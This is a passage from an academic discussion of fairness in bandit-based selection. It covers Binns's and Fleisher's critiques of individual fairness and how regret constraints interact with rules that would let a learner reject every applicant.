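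His main example is a college that finds lower test scores in group A than in group B. If its admissions panel concludes that adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from A by an average of 100 points, it can use a similarity metric that treats a 1500 from A as equal to a 1600 from B. If it believes that structural discrimination accounts for most of the difference, it can instead require equal selection rates. A panel that attributed the difference to applicants' own choices would have no reason to do either. On this view, the man and the employer disagree about what caused the gap in qualifications.

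Grazzi and colleagues' rule fits this analysis well. It uses the 2016 rule's idea of merit but adds the assumption that differences between groups should not count at all. For someone who accepts that assumption, the rule gives both equal selection rates and a meritocratic ranking.

Binns also questions how far individual fairness treats people as individuals. A model that gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features judges each person by what happened to others like them. Justice that treats each person as unique would require considering facts that the features leave out. Binns concludes that individual fairness is closer to group fairness with very small groups. This is literally true of FairBandits, because each of its arms is a class of applicants.

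His argument is about models that are already trained, and an important difference remains while a learner is still learning. If a group's rate is measured over a whole run, the learner can make up for rejecting one member of the group by accepting another later, which the 2016 rule never allows. A panel that agreed about the causes of inequality would still have to choose between these two constraints.

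Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, accepts individual fairness as one tool among several but denies that it can define fairness. In one counterexample, a college's advisory system recommends rejecting every applicant. Fleisher points out that similar people get similar treatment, yet those who could have succeeded at the college have a legitimate complaint. The 2016 rule and Lipschitz fairness both permit rejecting everyone when the learner may select nobody.

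Bandit algorithms partly avoid this problem because they must also keep regret low. A lender that rejected everyone would forgo profitable loans, and its regret would grow in proportion to $T$. But the need to keep regret low protects applicants only to the extent that the lender gains from accepting them. If every loan lost money on average, rejecting everyone would have zero regret.

Fleisher's other objections concern the metric. Methods that learn it from people's judgements may encode those people's implicit bias, which is a risk for the auditors and panels described earlier. Choosing a metric also requires moral judgements, so the metric cannot settle them. He adds that the values relevant to many tasks are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. A college might value both academic promise and what an applicant has overcome, even though no amount of one is equivalent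 to a given amount of the other. Measuring merit by expected reward avoids asking people for a metric, but the designer still has to decide how much each value contributes to the reward.
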